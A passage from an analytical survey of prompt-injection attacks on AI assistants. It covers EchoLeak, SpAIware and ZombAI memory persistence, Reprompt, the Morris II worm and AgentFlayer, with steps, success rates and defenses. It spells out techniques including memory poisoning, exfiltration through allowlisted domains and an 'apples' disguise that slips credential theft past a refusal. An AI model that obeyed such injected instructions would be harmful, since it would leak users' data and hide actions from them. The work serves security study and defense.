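Ravia calls the attack zero-click, but the employee had to ask Copilot something. By the standard that Nassi and colleagues applied to Gemini, it would be another "1/2-click" attack. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Microsoft knows of no attack on its customers. Reddy and Gujral describe EchoLeak as the first known use of prompt injection to steal data from a production system. This overstates its novelty, because EchoLeak was a demonstration by researchers, and Brodt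 and colleagues list earlier demonstrations against Bing Chat in 2023 and Slack AI in 2024.

Brodt and colleagues list "Auto RAG mix" as EchoLeak's privilege escalation in their table of attacks. The entry refers to Copilot automatically mixing the attacker's email with internal documents through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). This step is part of initial access, because it explains how the attacker's text ended up alongside confidential data. It is not a jailbreak, since Copilot does it before the model produces any output and would do the same with a harmless email.

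Ravia describes three obstacles, all in the software around the model: the classifier, the link filter and the browser's list of approved domains. He does not report that the model ever refused. The wording of the email might count as mild social engineering, but he presents it as a way past the classifier.

Elsewhere in the paper, Brodt and colleagues define jailbreaking more broadly, as bypassing any "safety or capability boundary" that would block the behaviour even with the instruction already in the context. The link filter and the list of domains were such boundaries, so bypassing them would count as jailbreaking. But then the table should name them instead of the retrieval step, and privilege would no longer mean the model's willingness.

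EchoLeak does involve escalation in the sense of authority. Ravia calls the technique "LLM scope violation", meaning that instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data without the user's consent. He compares the model to a Unix program that runs with its owner's rights no matter who starts it, and the attacker's email to a program with few rights that uses the first one to reach protected files, a pattern known as the confused deputy. Reddy and Gujral also call EchoLeak privilege escalation because an outsider's text reached internal data. The official record, as GCVE (2025) reproduces it, classifies the flaw as information disclosure and its cause as injection.

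Other entries in the same column raise similar doubts. Brodt and colleagues list "approval bypass" for an attack on the coding assistant Cursor, and "zero-click RAG" for one on Google's Gemini Enterprise. The number of stages in many of the catalogued attacks therefore depends on whether one accepts these labels or merges the two stages.

### The case for two stages

The distinction is still worth keeping because the two defenses fail for different reasons, and perfecting one would not fix the other. A model that never did anything its safety training forbade would still forward the invoices, since no safety rule prohibits forwarding mail. If a model always identified who had written each sentence and ignored instructions from strangers, its own user could still jailbreak it, because the user is entitled to give it instructions.

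These failures need different remedies. A developer can limit the damage from an injected email by removing the model's access to the mail-sending tool while that email is in the context, even if the model is fooled. Removing the tool doesn't stop a user from getting instructions for making a weapon, because the harmful output is only text. Better safety training and filters on the model's answers are more useful there. An investigator who identifies the failure therefore also shows the developer what to change. For EchoLeak, the fix would have been to keep outside email away from internal documents and block the routes by which data could leave, rather than to train the model to refuse more requests.

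Initial access and privilege escalation are harder to separate inside the model. Brodt and colleagues list training a model to rank instructions by their source as a defense against jailbreaking, although this training deals mainly with authority. The two stages may also share a cause. Willison describes research on "role confusion" in which changing the style of an attack's text, so that it looked less like the format the model expected, cut the average success rate from 61% to 10%. If models infer who is speaking partly from style, training them to identify the speaker better might reduce both kinds of attack, but developers would still need to limit what an application can do.

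### How well models resist

Attackers who can keep trying have broken defenses against both initial access and privilege escalation. *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 study by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, tested 12 published defenses with adaptive attacks, which the attacker revises after seeing how the system responds (summarized in Willison, 2025, *Prompt injection*). The original reports for most of the defenses gave attack success rates near zero. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

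In a 2025 study, Spotlighting, a defense against injection that marks untrusted text for the model, let through 28% of fixed attacks and 99% of adaptive ones. Circuit Breakers, a training method against jailbreaking, let through 8% and 100%. The study also ran a competition with 500 participants and a $20,000 prize fund, and the human attackers defeated every defense. These results give no reason to think that injection or jailbreaking is close to being solved. They do not show how often a single malicious email works, because the attackers could make many attempts and learn from each failure. Given their date, they also provide no figure for the newest models.

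Individual attempts often fail. Damianakis and Psounis collected the submissions from two public competitions and found that only about 2% of the distinct entries achieved their objective. This is compatible with the high rates in the adaptive study. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance, the probability of at least one success in 100 attempts would be

$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 0.87$$

Real attempts are not independent. One filter may stop a whole family of similar messages, but an attacker who studies the failures can do better than chance. Willison regards a defense that stops 99% of attacks as a failure for this reason. OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, called prompt injection an "unsolved security problem" in October 2025, when the company released a browser with an assistant that can act for its user.

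Defenses may also score well in tests because of the tasks chosen. Wang and colleagues tried eight defenses against injection and found none that combined trustworthy protection, useful performance and speed. Some that restricted the application's actions cost up to three times as much to run, and others refused so early that the assistant could not finish complex tasks. Many did well on existing benchmarks by suppressing whatever the assistant read from outside sources, which does little harm when the user's request already contains every instruction. The same defense fails when the user asks the assistant to follow the steps in an attached document, because the assistant then has to take instructions from text that somebody else wrote.

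## Reconnaissance, persistence and command and control

An injected prompt that the model follows can do its damage at once, as the stranger's email about the invoices does. But an attacker who wants more than one theft may not know the application, loses the prompt when the session ends, and can't change the email after sending it. Reconnaissance, persistence, and command and control address these three problems in turn.

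### Reconnaissance from inside the application

In Lockheed Martin's chain, reconnaissance comes first because the attacker has to study a target before preparing a file for it. In Brodt and colleagues' chain, it comes third, after the jailbreak, and the model carries it out. Once the attacker's text is in the context window, it instructs the model to list the files it can reach, the agents it can call (one that controls a terminal, for instance), the databases where instructions might survive, and the harmful actions these make possible. Much of this information is already in the tool descriptions. The model's list then becomes part of the context too, so the rest of the attacker's prompt can tell the model to choose from it.

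This order suits an attacker who does not know which application will read the text. Instructions on a compromised website might reach a browser assistant or a coding agent, and a prompt written for one application's tools would fail in the other. Placing reconnaissance after the jailbreak also makes sense, since a model may otherwise refuse to reveal its system prompt or tools. The stage is optional because attackers who target a single known product can plan every step in advance.

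Their catalogue of attacks contains one case, the 2024 demonstration by Cohen and colleagues in which a prompt led a shopping chatbot to alter the shop's database. The prompt began with a role-play jailbreak, then had the model search the application's context for valuable assets and work out what to do next.

Cohen and colleagues used direct injection, the easiest setting for this kind of reconnaissance because an attacker chatting with an application can read each reply and ask another question. An attacker who hides text on a web page sees no replies unless the prompt also makes the application send them out. Reconnaissance by the prompt itself would be most valuable there, but the catalogue has no example of it.

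### Probing before the attack

Attackers can also study an application before they attack it. Amit (2026), in *From Recon to Free Flights*, describes how this might work against Varda, a travel chatbot that he invented for the internet company Akamai. Varda has tools for flights, payments and email. It searches for flights, takes payment and then issues the booking. The attacker has only a customer's access and wants a ticket without paying. Because the example is fictional, it gives no evidence of how often the method works.

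The attacker first tries to learn the rules in Varda's system prompt. A customer can't read the prompt, but can request borderline actions and note the wording of the refusals, or ask what has to happen before Varda confirms a booking. The replies often paraphrase the rules. One rule is that Varda must not confirm a booking without a successful payment on record. The attacker then finds out which tools Varda can use and learns that the booking tool requires two identifiers, one for the flight offer and one for the payment.

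In two more phases, the attacker researches the format of a payment record and the contents of the database. The attacker can then insert a fake payment result into the conversation. The model treats the conversation so far as fact, so it may skip the payment step and book the flight. Amit's main remedy is to have the booking tool check the database for the payment.

The promptware chain starts when the attacker plants text, so it has no stage for this earlier research. An analyst would record the Varda attack as initial access followed by fraud, perhaps with privilege escalation in between, and leave reconnaissance blank, even though most of the attacker's effort went into learning what to fake. ATT&CK has separate tactics for reconnaissance, which is research before a break-in, and discovery, which is exploration after it. Brodt and colleagues use "reconnaissance" for something closer to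 ATT&CK's discovery.

A kill chain that leaves out the attacker's earlier research also leaves out a warning sign for defenders. A customer who keeps asking about refund rules and is repeatedly refused leaves a trail in the company's logs before any money is missing. The warning is most useful for an application like Varda, where the attacker has to question the same system they intend to rob. With Gemini or ChatGPT, an attacker can experiment in their own account, where the victim can't see the activity, although the vendor might.

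### Two ways for instructions to return

Brodt and colleagues define persistence as the survival of malicious instructions beyond a single inference and across sessions. The instructions survive only if they are somewhere the application will read again. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example much like the stranger's email. An assistant without memory that follows the email may leak one invoice, but one that saves the instruction as its owner's preference may forward every future invoice, long after the email has left the context window.

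The two kinds of persistence differ in how the text gets back into the context.

| | Retrieval-dependent | Retrieval-independent |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker leaves behind | An email, document or calendar entry that contains instructions | A note in the assistant's memory |
| What brings it back | A request for which the application fetches that item | Any new session that uses memory |
| How likely it is to return | It varies with the request and tends to fall as newer items compete | Certain while the note remains |
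| What removes it | Deleting the item and any copy in the search index | Deleting the note (deleting the page it came from has no effect) |

Brodt and colleagues write that retrieval-independent persistence guarantees reactivation. It does guarantee that the injected text returns to the context window, but the model may still ignore it.

They also separate the two kinds by location, placing one in outside data stores and the other in the application's own memory. This division is unreliable because many memory systems work by search. They save thousands of notes and load only those that resemble the current request, so a poisoned note in such a memory is, in practice, retrieval-dependent. For a defender, the important distinction is whether the application loads the text every time or only when a search selects it.

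### SpAIware

The best-known example of retrieval-independent persistence is SpAIware, an attack on ChatGPT's memory by Johann Rehberger, described in *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* on his blog, Embrace The Red. The victim asks ChatGPT to read an untrusted web page or document. Text on the page gets the model to call its memory tool and save an instruction, which ChatGPT then loads into every new conversation. Following this instruction, the model adds an image to its replies whose web address carries data to the attacker, as in EchoLeak. Here the data was what the user typed and what ChatGPT answered. Rehberger made the image invisible so the user wouldn't notice it.

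OpenAI had known about the image technique since April 2023. In December 2023 it introduced url_safe, which checked whether an address was safe to display. But the check ran in the app on the user's device, and at first only the web version had it. The iPhone app remained vulnerable, and OpenAI released new Mac and Android apps without the check. In May 2024 Rehberger reported that a web page could plant false memories. OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue rather than a security issue. In June he submitted a working demonstration of continuous data theft, and OpenAI fixed the Mac app in September.

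The fix stopped attackers from sending out conversations by the image route, but a web page could still write to ChatGPT's memory, as Rehberger pointed out at the time. OpenAI had blocked the attack at the actions on objective stage and left persistence in place, so a planted note could still cause ChatGPT to give the user false information. Rehberger recommended that users regularly review their stored memories and delete any they did not recognise. They could also turn memory off or use temporary chats, which do not load it.

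### How often a poisoned memory takes effect

SpAIware showed that a planted memory can work, but not how often. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) divides that question into three: whether the application stores the attacker's meaning in memory, whether a later request retrieves it, and whether the model then acts on it. An attack can fail at any of these steps, so a high success rate at one does not imply a high success rate for the whole attack.

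In *MemoryGraft*, Srivastava and He (2025) measured retrieval in MetaGPT's DataInterpreter, a data-analysis agent that keeps records of past tasks to imitate in similar ones. The agent ran on GPT-4o. Of the 110 records in its memory, 100 described sound practice. The other ten described unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping a check and marking it as passed, and carried labels like "validated" and "safe". These poisoned records contained false examples of success and did not need to give the model an order, so a filter that looks for commands might miss them.

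Srivastava and He then ran 12 ordinary requests. The agent searched its memory by shared words and by similarity of meaning, taking up to three records from each search. It retrieved 48 records in total, of which 23 were poisoned:

$$\frac{23}{48} \approx 0.48 \qquad \text{compared with} \qquad \frac{10}{110} \approx 0.09$$

The poisoned records turned up about five times as often as expected from their share of the memory, and would keep turning up until someone purged it.

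The experiment gives much less support to the paper's claim that the agent adopts the shortcuts, because the reported figures cover only what the agent retrieved. The researchers also wrote all the records and requests themselves. The attack relies on an agent that runs code it finds in documentation, and an attacker who can get an agent to run code has more direct ways to do harm. The code in the attacker's note builds the whole memory, including the valid records.

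Yang and colleagues tested how poisoned memory affects an agent's behaviour. They built 155 sequences of tasks in office work, travel, banking and Slack messaging, and connected the agent to each of five open-source memory systems. In the main experiment, they added malicious text once, to a tool result in the first session, and then let the agent continue its ordinary work. Every session began with an empty context window, so the text could affect later tasks only through memory. The table gives the results for sequences within one field of work, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The last column gives the results for malicious text that another model had rewritten over several rounds of testing against the same memory system.

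| Memory system | Runs that stored the text | Later tasks that retrieved it | Tasks affected, of those that retrieved it | All later tasks affected | All later tasks affected, improved text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 23.4% | 21.0% | 44.0% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 23.2% | 7.8% | 9.3% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 23.6% | 15.3% | 46.3% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 13.9% | 7.9% | 21.0% |
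| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 23.7% | 20.4% | 29.8% |

The share of later tasks affected is the product of the two columns before it. For A-MEM,

$$0.898 \times 0.234 \approx 0.21$$

Four of the systems stored the text almost every time, yet the share of later tasks affected ranged from 8% to 21%. Graphiti did well because it stores complete records but returns only short facts drawn from them, which often omitted the malicious instruction. Mem0 also extracts facts, but does so when it writes to memory, so it often didn't store the text.

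Letta is the closest of the five systems to retrieval-independent persistence, because it supplies its core memory in every session. The attack affected at least one later task in 17% of Letta's runs and 46% of A-MEM's, but the two systems differed much less in the share of all later tasks affected. If the affected runs were of average length, the instruction took effect in about nine out of ten later tasks in Letta's affected runs and in fewer than half in A-MEM's. Once the instruction was in Letta's core memory, it apparently stayed in force. In longer sequences of up to 60 sessions, its effect faded in the other four systems but held steady at about 15% of tasks in Letta.

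Letta's result reversed when its memory already contained about 50 harmless conversations. It retrieved the poison in 8% of later tasks, down from 56%, and none of them showed any effect. Yang and colleagues suggest that the existing notes influenced what Letta promoted to its core memory. The other four systems remained vulnerable, though less so. With Memora, the attack affected only 5% of later tasks but at least one task in 45% of the runs. A new user's assistant may therefore be easier to poison than one with a long history. The tests used open-source systems, and ChatGPT's or Gemini's memory may behave differently.

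Deleting a poisoned memory can leave copies of the planted instruction in place. When an agent acts on the instruction, it may save a record of that session, which contains the instruction again. In the study, about 40% of the A-MEM retrievals that returned poisoned memories included such copies, and the share rose to 63% with the improved text.

Other measurements from 2026 suggest the same but are harder to compare. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) reports an average attack success rate of 50% across two agents, with more success against agents that read and write memory more aggressively. It also found that defenses against ordinary prompt injection only partly covered memory attacks. *MemPoison* (2026) found that filters applied when the application writes to memory were much less effective against anything subtler than a plainly corrupted entry. According to Yang and colleagues,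 some of the entries that got through became harmful only in combination or after a later trigger.

### Persistence or delivery

Suppose the stranger's email has arrived but the owner has not yet asked for a summary. The instructions lie dormant in a data store until the application fetches them, which fits Brodt and colleagues' description of retrieval-dependent persistence. But initial access is complete only when the text enters the context window, which has not happened yet. By these definitions, the attack has reached the fourth stage, persistence, before finishing the first.

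Lockheed Martin's analysts would place an unread malicious email at the delivery stage, and nobody would say that a virus had persisted on a computer because its file was still in the inbox. Brodt and colleagues nevertheless list retrieval-dependent persistence for EchoLeak and for the calendar attack on Gemini. EchoLeak's email to a Copilot user needed only one retrieval to leak data.

A stricter rule would count an attack as persistent only if its text can act again after acting once. EchoLeak's email would still qualify because it could stay in the mailbox and leak more data when the user asks another question, although the first leak did not depend on that. A message to an assistant that reads each incoming email once and never searches old mail would not qualify. In practice, persistence would then mean that a defender who discovers the attack still has something to delete.

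### ChatGPT ZombAI

Command and control lets the attacker replace persistent instructions later. According to Brodt and colleagues, it requires persistence and an application that fetches untrusted content from the internet. If a saved note makes the model revisit a certain page, the attacker can give it new instructions by editing that page, without contacting the victim again.

Rehberger built such a system for ChatGPT and reported it to OpenAI in early October 2024, shortly after the SpAIware fix. He called a remotely controlled ChatGPT a "ZombAI". In the attack described in Embrace The Red's *AI Domination*, the victim first has ChatGPT open a GitHub issue, a public discussion page attached to a software project. Text on the page gets the model to save a memory, as in SpAIware. This memory tells ChatGPT to visit another GitHub issue whenever the user starts a conversation or says hello,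 and to follow the instructions there without mentioning them. Rehberger imagined that in a real attack ChatGPT would visit the second issue once a day.

ChatGPT cached the pages it visited, so returning to the same address might have produced old instructions. Rehberger avoided this by including a counter in the memory. Each time, the model increased the number, saved it and opened the issue with that number, so the attacker only had to publish issues 1, 2, 3 and so on. The first issue changed the user's name in ChatGPT's memory. A later one made ChatGPT generate a picture based on the false memories that earlier instructions had planted.

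OpenAI's url_safe check also restricted which sites ChatGPT could visit while influenced by an injection. Rehberger put his instructions on GitHub because it passed the check. But he could not use GitHub to collect stolen data, because outsiders can't read its server logs. He needed another approved site where the attacker could see incoming requests, and found one in Azure Blob Storage, Microsoft's file-hosting service. ChatGPT sent the data as part of a web address, and the owner of the storage account could read it in the log.

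ZombAI meets both conditions for command and control without installing a program on the victim's computer. It is slower and less reliable than a conventional backdoor, because the attacker has to wait for the user to start a conversation and for the model to follow the note.

Brodt and colleagues identify this attack as the first promptware-native command and control, but the idea is older. Slides from Kai Greshake's talk at Black Hat (2023) already listed fetching instructions from a control server and infecting an assistant's memory, and raised the possibility of botnets made of language models. Rehberger made the idea work against a product with many users.

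### Reprompt

The catalogue's only other case of promptware-native command and control is Reprompt, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot Personal that the security company Varonis disclosed in January 2026. According to Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026), the victim only had to click once on a genuine Microsoft link. The link's web address contained a prompt that started the attack as soon as Copilot opened. Copilot then fetched prompts from the attacker's server one at a time, following each before fetching the next, so the attacker could decide what to steal next while the attack was running.

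Reprompt did not need to store anything in Copilot's memory. Brodt and colleagues label its persistence "session", meaning the foothold does not carry over to the next session. That limit is less firm than it sounds, since BeyondMachines' *Reprompt* reports that data exfiltration continued after the user closed the Copilot session.

Reprompt fits poorly with the claim that command and control requires persistence, because Brodt and colleagues define persistence as survival across sessions. They have to loosen that definition to include the attack. A weaker requirement, that something makes the model go back for more instructions at least once, would cover both known cases. In ZombAI a saved memory did this, and in Reprompt each set of instructions led to the next. This matters to developers because an attacker can remotely control even an assistant with no memory for as long as a session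 lasts.

### When conventional malware takes over

Two other attacks by Rehberger also gave the attacker remote control, but the model was no longer involved once the attacker had it. One targeted Claude Computer Use, an Anthropic feature that lets the model operate a computer, in October 2024. The other targeted Devin, a coding agent, in 2025. In both cases the model visited a web page with malicious instructions and ran the attacker's code, an ordinary remote-control program (Sliver, in Devin's case) that connected the machine to the attacker's server.

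Brodt and colleagues leave the command and control column blank for both attacks and record the connection under actions on objective. They reason that the prompt provided only the way in, while control and persistence worked entirely outside the model. In the 2011 chain, the same events would count as installation and command and control. The attacker therefore had remote control of the machine despite the blank entries, but not through the prompt.

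The distinction tells a defender where to look. Antivirus software would find no malicious program in the ZombAI attack, and the remedy is to delete the memory. On the machine running Devin, clearing the assistant's memory would leave the remote-control program in place, and the attacker would no longer need the model. Attackers who can run code have good reason to prefer conventional malware, because it carries out commands exactly. Brodt and colleagues find that most attacks that manage to run code switch to it. Control through prompts is more useful against assistants that can browse the web but can't run programs on the user's machine.

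### What vendors have changed

Microsoft patched Reprompt in January 2026, according to TechRepublic's *How ‘Reprompt’ Attack Let Hackers Steal Data From Microsoft Copilot* (2026). It is less clear what OpenAI has done to protect ChatGPT's memory. When Rehberger reported ZombAI, he recommended that ChatGPT ask users before saving a memory and stop calling tools automatically once untrusted text was in the conversation. His post does not mention a fix. *‘ZombieAgent’ Attack Let Researchers Take Over ChatGPT* (TripleHelix, 2026), a post on a security forum, relays that the security company Radware announced ZombieAgent in January 2026. This attack again planted lasting instructions in ChatGPT's memory, so any changes OpenAI had made since 2024 had not made the memory safe from injected text.

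Attackers can exploit a list of approved sites if it includes services that anyone can use. ZombAI relied on two such services that OpenAI trusted. Rehberger found the same weakness in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and describes it in Embrace The Red's *Turning ChatGPT Codex Into A ZombAI Agent*. Codex offered a preset list of sites, called "Common Dependencies", for downloading software that projects usually need. Some of those sites let anyone set up a server, so an injected prompt could connect Codex to an attacker and give them full remote control. OpenAI had invited feedback on the list but had not acted on it when Rehberger wrote. He advises developers to allow only the exact addresses their project needs.

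## Lateral movement and actions on objective

An attacker who controls one assistant, as Rehberger did with ZombAI, has one victim and access to whatever that assistant can reach. Lateral movement spreads the attack to other victims and systems, and actions on objective carry out the intended harm. These are the sixth and seventh stages of the promptware kill chain, although a single model reply can accomplish both.

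### Mechanisms and boundaries

In January 2026, Brodt and colleagues divided lateral movement by mechanism. In self-replication, the model copies the attacker's prompt into something it sends. In permission-based movement, the prompt uses the assistant's existing rights over other applications. In pipeline-based movement, the prompt spreads as one system's output becomes the next system's input. In the February version, they divided lateral movement by whether it crosses a boundary between agents, between applications on a device, or between users or devices.

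These divisions are independent, so one attack can combine mechanisms and cross several boundaries. The table shows the January version's example of each mechanism.

| Attack | Mechanism | What it crossed |
|---|---|---|
| Morris II | Self-replication | From one user's mailbox to another's |
| Calendar attack on Gemini | Use of permissions | From one agent to another, then to the Zoom app on the same phone |
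| AgentFlayer | Data pipeline | From a company's support desk to its programmers' task list and code editor |

The boundary is more useful after an attack, because the defender can use it to decide whom to warn and which systems to inspect. A developer needs to know the mechanism to prevent the next attack.

### Morris II

A worm is malware that copies itself to new computers, often without any action by their users. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, built one for email assistants and named it Morris II after the Morris Worm of 1988. The attacker sends one email to someone whose assistant stores incoming mail and searches it when drafting new messages. They do not need to know which model or search method the assistant uses.

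The email contains a jailbreak ($j$), an instruction to copy the prompt into the output ($r$) and an instruction to do something harmful ($m$), with ordinary text before and after. The attack works if the model $G$ turns one infected email into another:

$$G(\text{pre}_1 \,\|\, j \,\|\, r \,\|\, m \,\|\, \text{suf}_1) \rightarrow \text{pre}_2 \,\|\, j \,\|\, r \,\|\, m \,\|\, p_2 \,\|\, \text{suf}_2$$

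The double bars join pieces of text. The ordinary text (pre and suf) can change with every message, and $p_2$ is the result of the harmful instruction, such as a list of phone numbers from the victim's other emails. Since the output repeats $j$, $r$ and $m$ unchanged, the next assistant that retrieves the message receives the same instructions. The theft and the copying happen in the same reply, so the attack carries out its objective each time it spreads, not just at the end.

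To avoid releasing a worm, the team wrote their own email assistant and ran it on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. They gave each of 20 employees a mailbox containing the worm and 100 real emails from an archive of the American energy company Enron. The assistant wrote new emails from a subject line, expanded drafts and answered incoming messages, 1,000 times each. The team measured how often the search retrieved the worm, how often the output contained an exact copy of it, and how often the output leaked at least one sensitive item, then multiplied the three rates. With 20 emails in the context window, the combined rate was about 20% for replies and expanded drafts. It was lower for emails written from a subject line, because the worm opened with a paragraph about Enron and the subject lines did not mention the company.

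The 20% figure depends heavily on the small mailboxes. Twenty emails are about a fifth of the mailbox, so a random search would have retrieved the worm about 20% of the time, and the attacker's choice of opening text did not improve much on that. When the assistant retrieved 70% of the mailbox, the Enron paragraph got the worm into the context 77% of the time, while a friendly greeting did so only 20% of the time. In a mailbox of 10,000 messages, a random choice of 20 would include the worm once in 500 attempts. An attacker would need text that matches many different requests, like the text the EchoLeak researchers wrote for Copilot.

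Cohen and colleagues also tested whether the worm deteriorated as it spread. They passed it through 20 mailboxes in a row, in 50 different orders, placing it in the context each time. More than 90% of the chains were still copying the prompt and leaking data up to the 11th mailbox. By the 20th, the rate was between 40% and 80%, depending on how many other emails were in the context. Results also varied by model. With ten emails in the context, Claude 3.5 Sonnet still copied the worm almost every time at the 20th mailbox, while Gemini 1.5 Pro copied it 64% of the time.

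How fast the worm would spread depends on how people use their assistants. If an infected user sends $n$ assistant-written emails to people whose mailboxes are still clean, the expected number of new infections at the 20% rate is

$$R = 0.2n$$

The worm grows only if $R$ is above 1, so each infected user has to send more than five assistant-written emails to different people. *Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, 2025), the version published at a computer security conference, reports much faster growth, with each infected client compromising 20 others in the first one to three days. At the earlier rate of one infection per five emails, that would take about 100 emails, which few users send in three days. The abstract calls this spread "super-linear". The January promptware paper cites the same work but calls the spread "sub-linear", which is probably a slip, since 20 infections per client could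 produce 400 in the next round.

The Morris II worm is poorly suited to stealing data. Its prompt affects what an email says but not where it goes, so the victim's secrets reach the victim's own correspondents and not the attacker. Cohen and colleagues therefore say the theft is meant to embarrass the victim. The model also makes up some of the data. In a test limited to email addresses, 26% of the addresses it listed did not appear in the ten emails it was given, often because it had generated an address from a person's name. The worm is better suited to spreading spam, propaganda and phishing links, because they don't need to reach a particular recipient.

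The user may also notice the attack, because the copied prompt and the leaked data both appear in the draft. Invisible characters could hide the prompt but not the data. The worm therefore depends on users who send drafts without reading them, or on an assistant that sends mail by itself. Its creators call it "zero-click", which *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* takes to mean only that the recipient need not open an attachment or follow a link. The paper treats Morris II as proof that such a worm is feasible, not as evidence that one has spread through public email.

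In December 2025 Rehberger presented AgentHopper, which applies the idea to coding assistants. It spreads through git repositories, which store a project's shared files and their history. Brodt and colleagues list the repository as its means of both persistence and propagation. The instructions remain in the project's files, and other programmers receive them when they download the latest version. This avoids one weakness of Morris II, because a coding assistant normally reads the project it is working on and does not have to find one message among thousands.

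A worm can use a language model without being promptware. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a worm that runs on a model the attacker supplies and uses that model to devise a separate attack for each computer it encounters. The researchers tested it in a closed virtual network. The worm breaks into ordinary machines and does not need to manipulate anyone's assistant, so the 2011 chain describes it better.

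### Detecting a prompt that copies itself

Cohen and colleagues also built a detector, the Virtual Donkey. Since a self-replicating prompt appears in both the model's input and its output, the detector compares the output with each email in the context. It uses three standard measures of text overlap, keeps the highest score on each, and gives these scores to a simple statistical classifier. If the classifier finds a match, the application warns the user before the email goes out.

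In the main test, the detector caught every worm and raised a false alarm on 1.5% of harmless emails. The team then tried worms and mailboxes that differed from the training data. The table gives the results at the default threshold, and the false alarms that a threshold low enough to catch every worm would produce.

| Test | Worms caught, default threshold | False alarms, default threshold | False alarms when catching every worm |
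|---|---|---|---|
| Same worm, Enron emails | 100% | 2.8% | 1.5% |
| Worm that makes the assistant write like a cowboy | 100% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Worm that adds a phishing link | 99.3% | 1.3% | 82.2% |
| Worm that advertises a shop | 99.9% | 1.6% | 87.7% |
| Worms with other jailbreaks | 98.8% | 2.6% | 48.6% |
| Same worm, Hillary Clinton's emails | 93.6% | 12.3% | 86.4% |

The perfect detection that the abstract advertises does not carry over to most of the unfamiliar cases, where catching every worm would mean flagging about half or more of all harmless mail. But a detector need not be perfect to stop a worm. It only has to catch enough copies that each infected user infects fewer than one other person. If each user would otherwise infect 20 people, the detector has to stop a share $d$ of the copies such that

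$$20(1-d) < 1 \quad\text{so}\quad d > 0.95$$

At the default threshold, the detector passes this mark in every test except the one on Clinton's emails. This assumes that every assistant runs the detector and that users never send a flagged message. That is optimistic, because almost all of the warnings will be false.

It also assumes that attackers do not adapt, and Cohen and colleagues did not test the detector against attackers who do. The obvious adaptation is to have the model reword the prompt each time. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) examines this problem with DonkeyRail, a later public detector from the same line of research. The experimenters used invented emails containing an instruction to do harmless arithmetic, and checked whether a later assistant followed it. After they adjusted the threshold to reduce false alarms, the detector caught one output that passed the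 instruction on and still flagged 15 legitimate replies. Harmless replies may quote earlier messages at length, and a reworded instruction can work with few of its original words. Overlap between texts is therefore a good sign of a worm that copies itself exactly, as the original Morris II did, but it does not reliably reveal instructions that spread in other forms.

### A support ticket that reaches the code editor

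AgentFlayer, an attack that the security company Zenity published in August 2025, starts with a message to a company's customer support. The support software, Zendesk, turns the message into a ticket. Many companies automatically copy Zendesk tickets into Jira, where their programmers track work, so the attacker's text appears among the company's internal tasks and looks like one of them.

The attacker's ticket has no effect until a programmer asks Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, to summarize the open tickets. Cursor fetches them through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside tools, and the attacker's text enters the context window. The attacker wants credentials, the keys that let a program log in to other services. Cursor might refuse a plain request for keys, so the attacker asks it to find "apples" and defines an apple as a long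 string that starts with the same characters as a common type of access token. Cursor searches the project and any other files it can read on the programmer's computer, then sends what it finds to the attacker's web address. If the programmer has switched on auto-run mode, Cursor does all this without asking for approval.

Brodt and colleagues identify two things as the lateral movement in this attack. In one passage, it is the ticket's transfer from Zendesk through Jira to Cursor. But no model has read the text at that point, so by their own definition the transfer is still part of initial access. In another passage, it is Cursor's search of files outside the ticketing system. That search does happen after the compromise, but it relies on permissions Cursor already has, not on a pipeline.

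The calendar attack is a better example of pipeline-based movement, because the instructions passed from Gemini's calendar agent to its orchestrator after the attack had entered the application.

### Whether using a second tool is movement

On an ordinary network, an intruder who moves laterally gains control of a second machine or account, and the defenders have to clean up both. When Gemini opened Zoom, one assistant was using two tools that its owner had already granted it. The attacker gained no new account and the malicious instructions never entered Zoom, so this was not lateral movement in that sense.

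Brodt and colleagues count this as lateral movement because the harm reaches systems far beyond the entry point. For instance, a calendar title ended up controlling a camera. They are right about the reach, but reach is a measure of the damage, which the chain already covers under actions on objective. Their classification also makes the number of stages depend on how a company packages its software. The stranger's email about the invoices causes no lateral movement if one application both reads and sends mail, but the same email with the same result would count as lateral movement if separate applications did the reading and the sending.

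The attack on Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, is harder to classify. Researchers put instructions in a GitHub issue, and the browser's assistant followed them, opening the user's Gmail and posting private messages on the public issue. The attack began on one service and took data from another, as an intruder might with a stolen password. But the attacker did not have to steal anything because the browser was already logged in to both services, which makes this a confused deputy, as with the email assistant.

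A stricter definition would count lateral movement only when the attacker's instructions or control reach somewhere new. Morris II and AgentHopper would qualify because deleting the original email or file leaves copies elsewhere. The passage from Gemini's calendar agent to its orchestrator would also qualify, since the text crossed a boundary that Google had built to contain it. Opening Zoom and searching the programmer's files would not. The broader definition is useful in practice because it leads developers to consider what else the assistant can reach and how its tools could be combined. A developer who reviews a calendar reader and an app launcher separately may find both harmless.

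### What limits the harm

Brodt and colleagues name three factors that limit what an attack can achieve. Tool access determines what the attacker can try to do. Permission scope determines how much damage each tool can cause. The degree of automation affects how likely the damage is, because an application that requires a person's approval before acting gives that person a chance to stop the attack. None of the three depends on how easily an injected prompt can manipulate the model, so a developer can reduce the harm without solving prompt injection.

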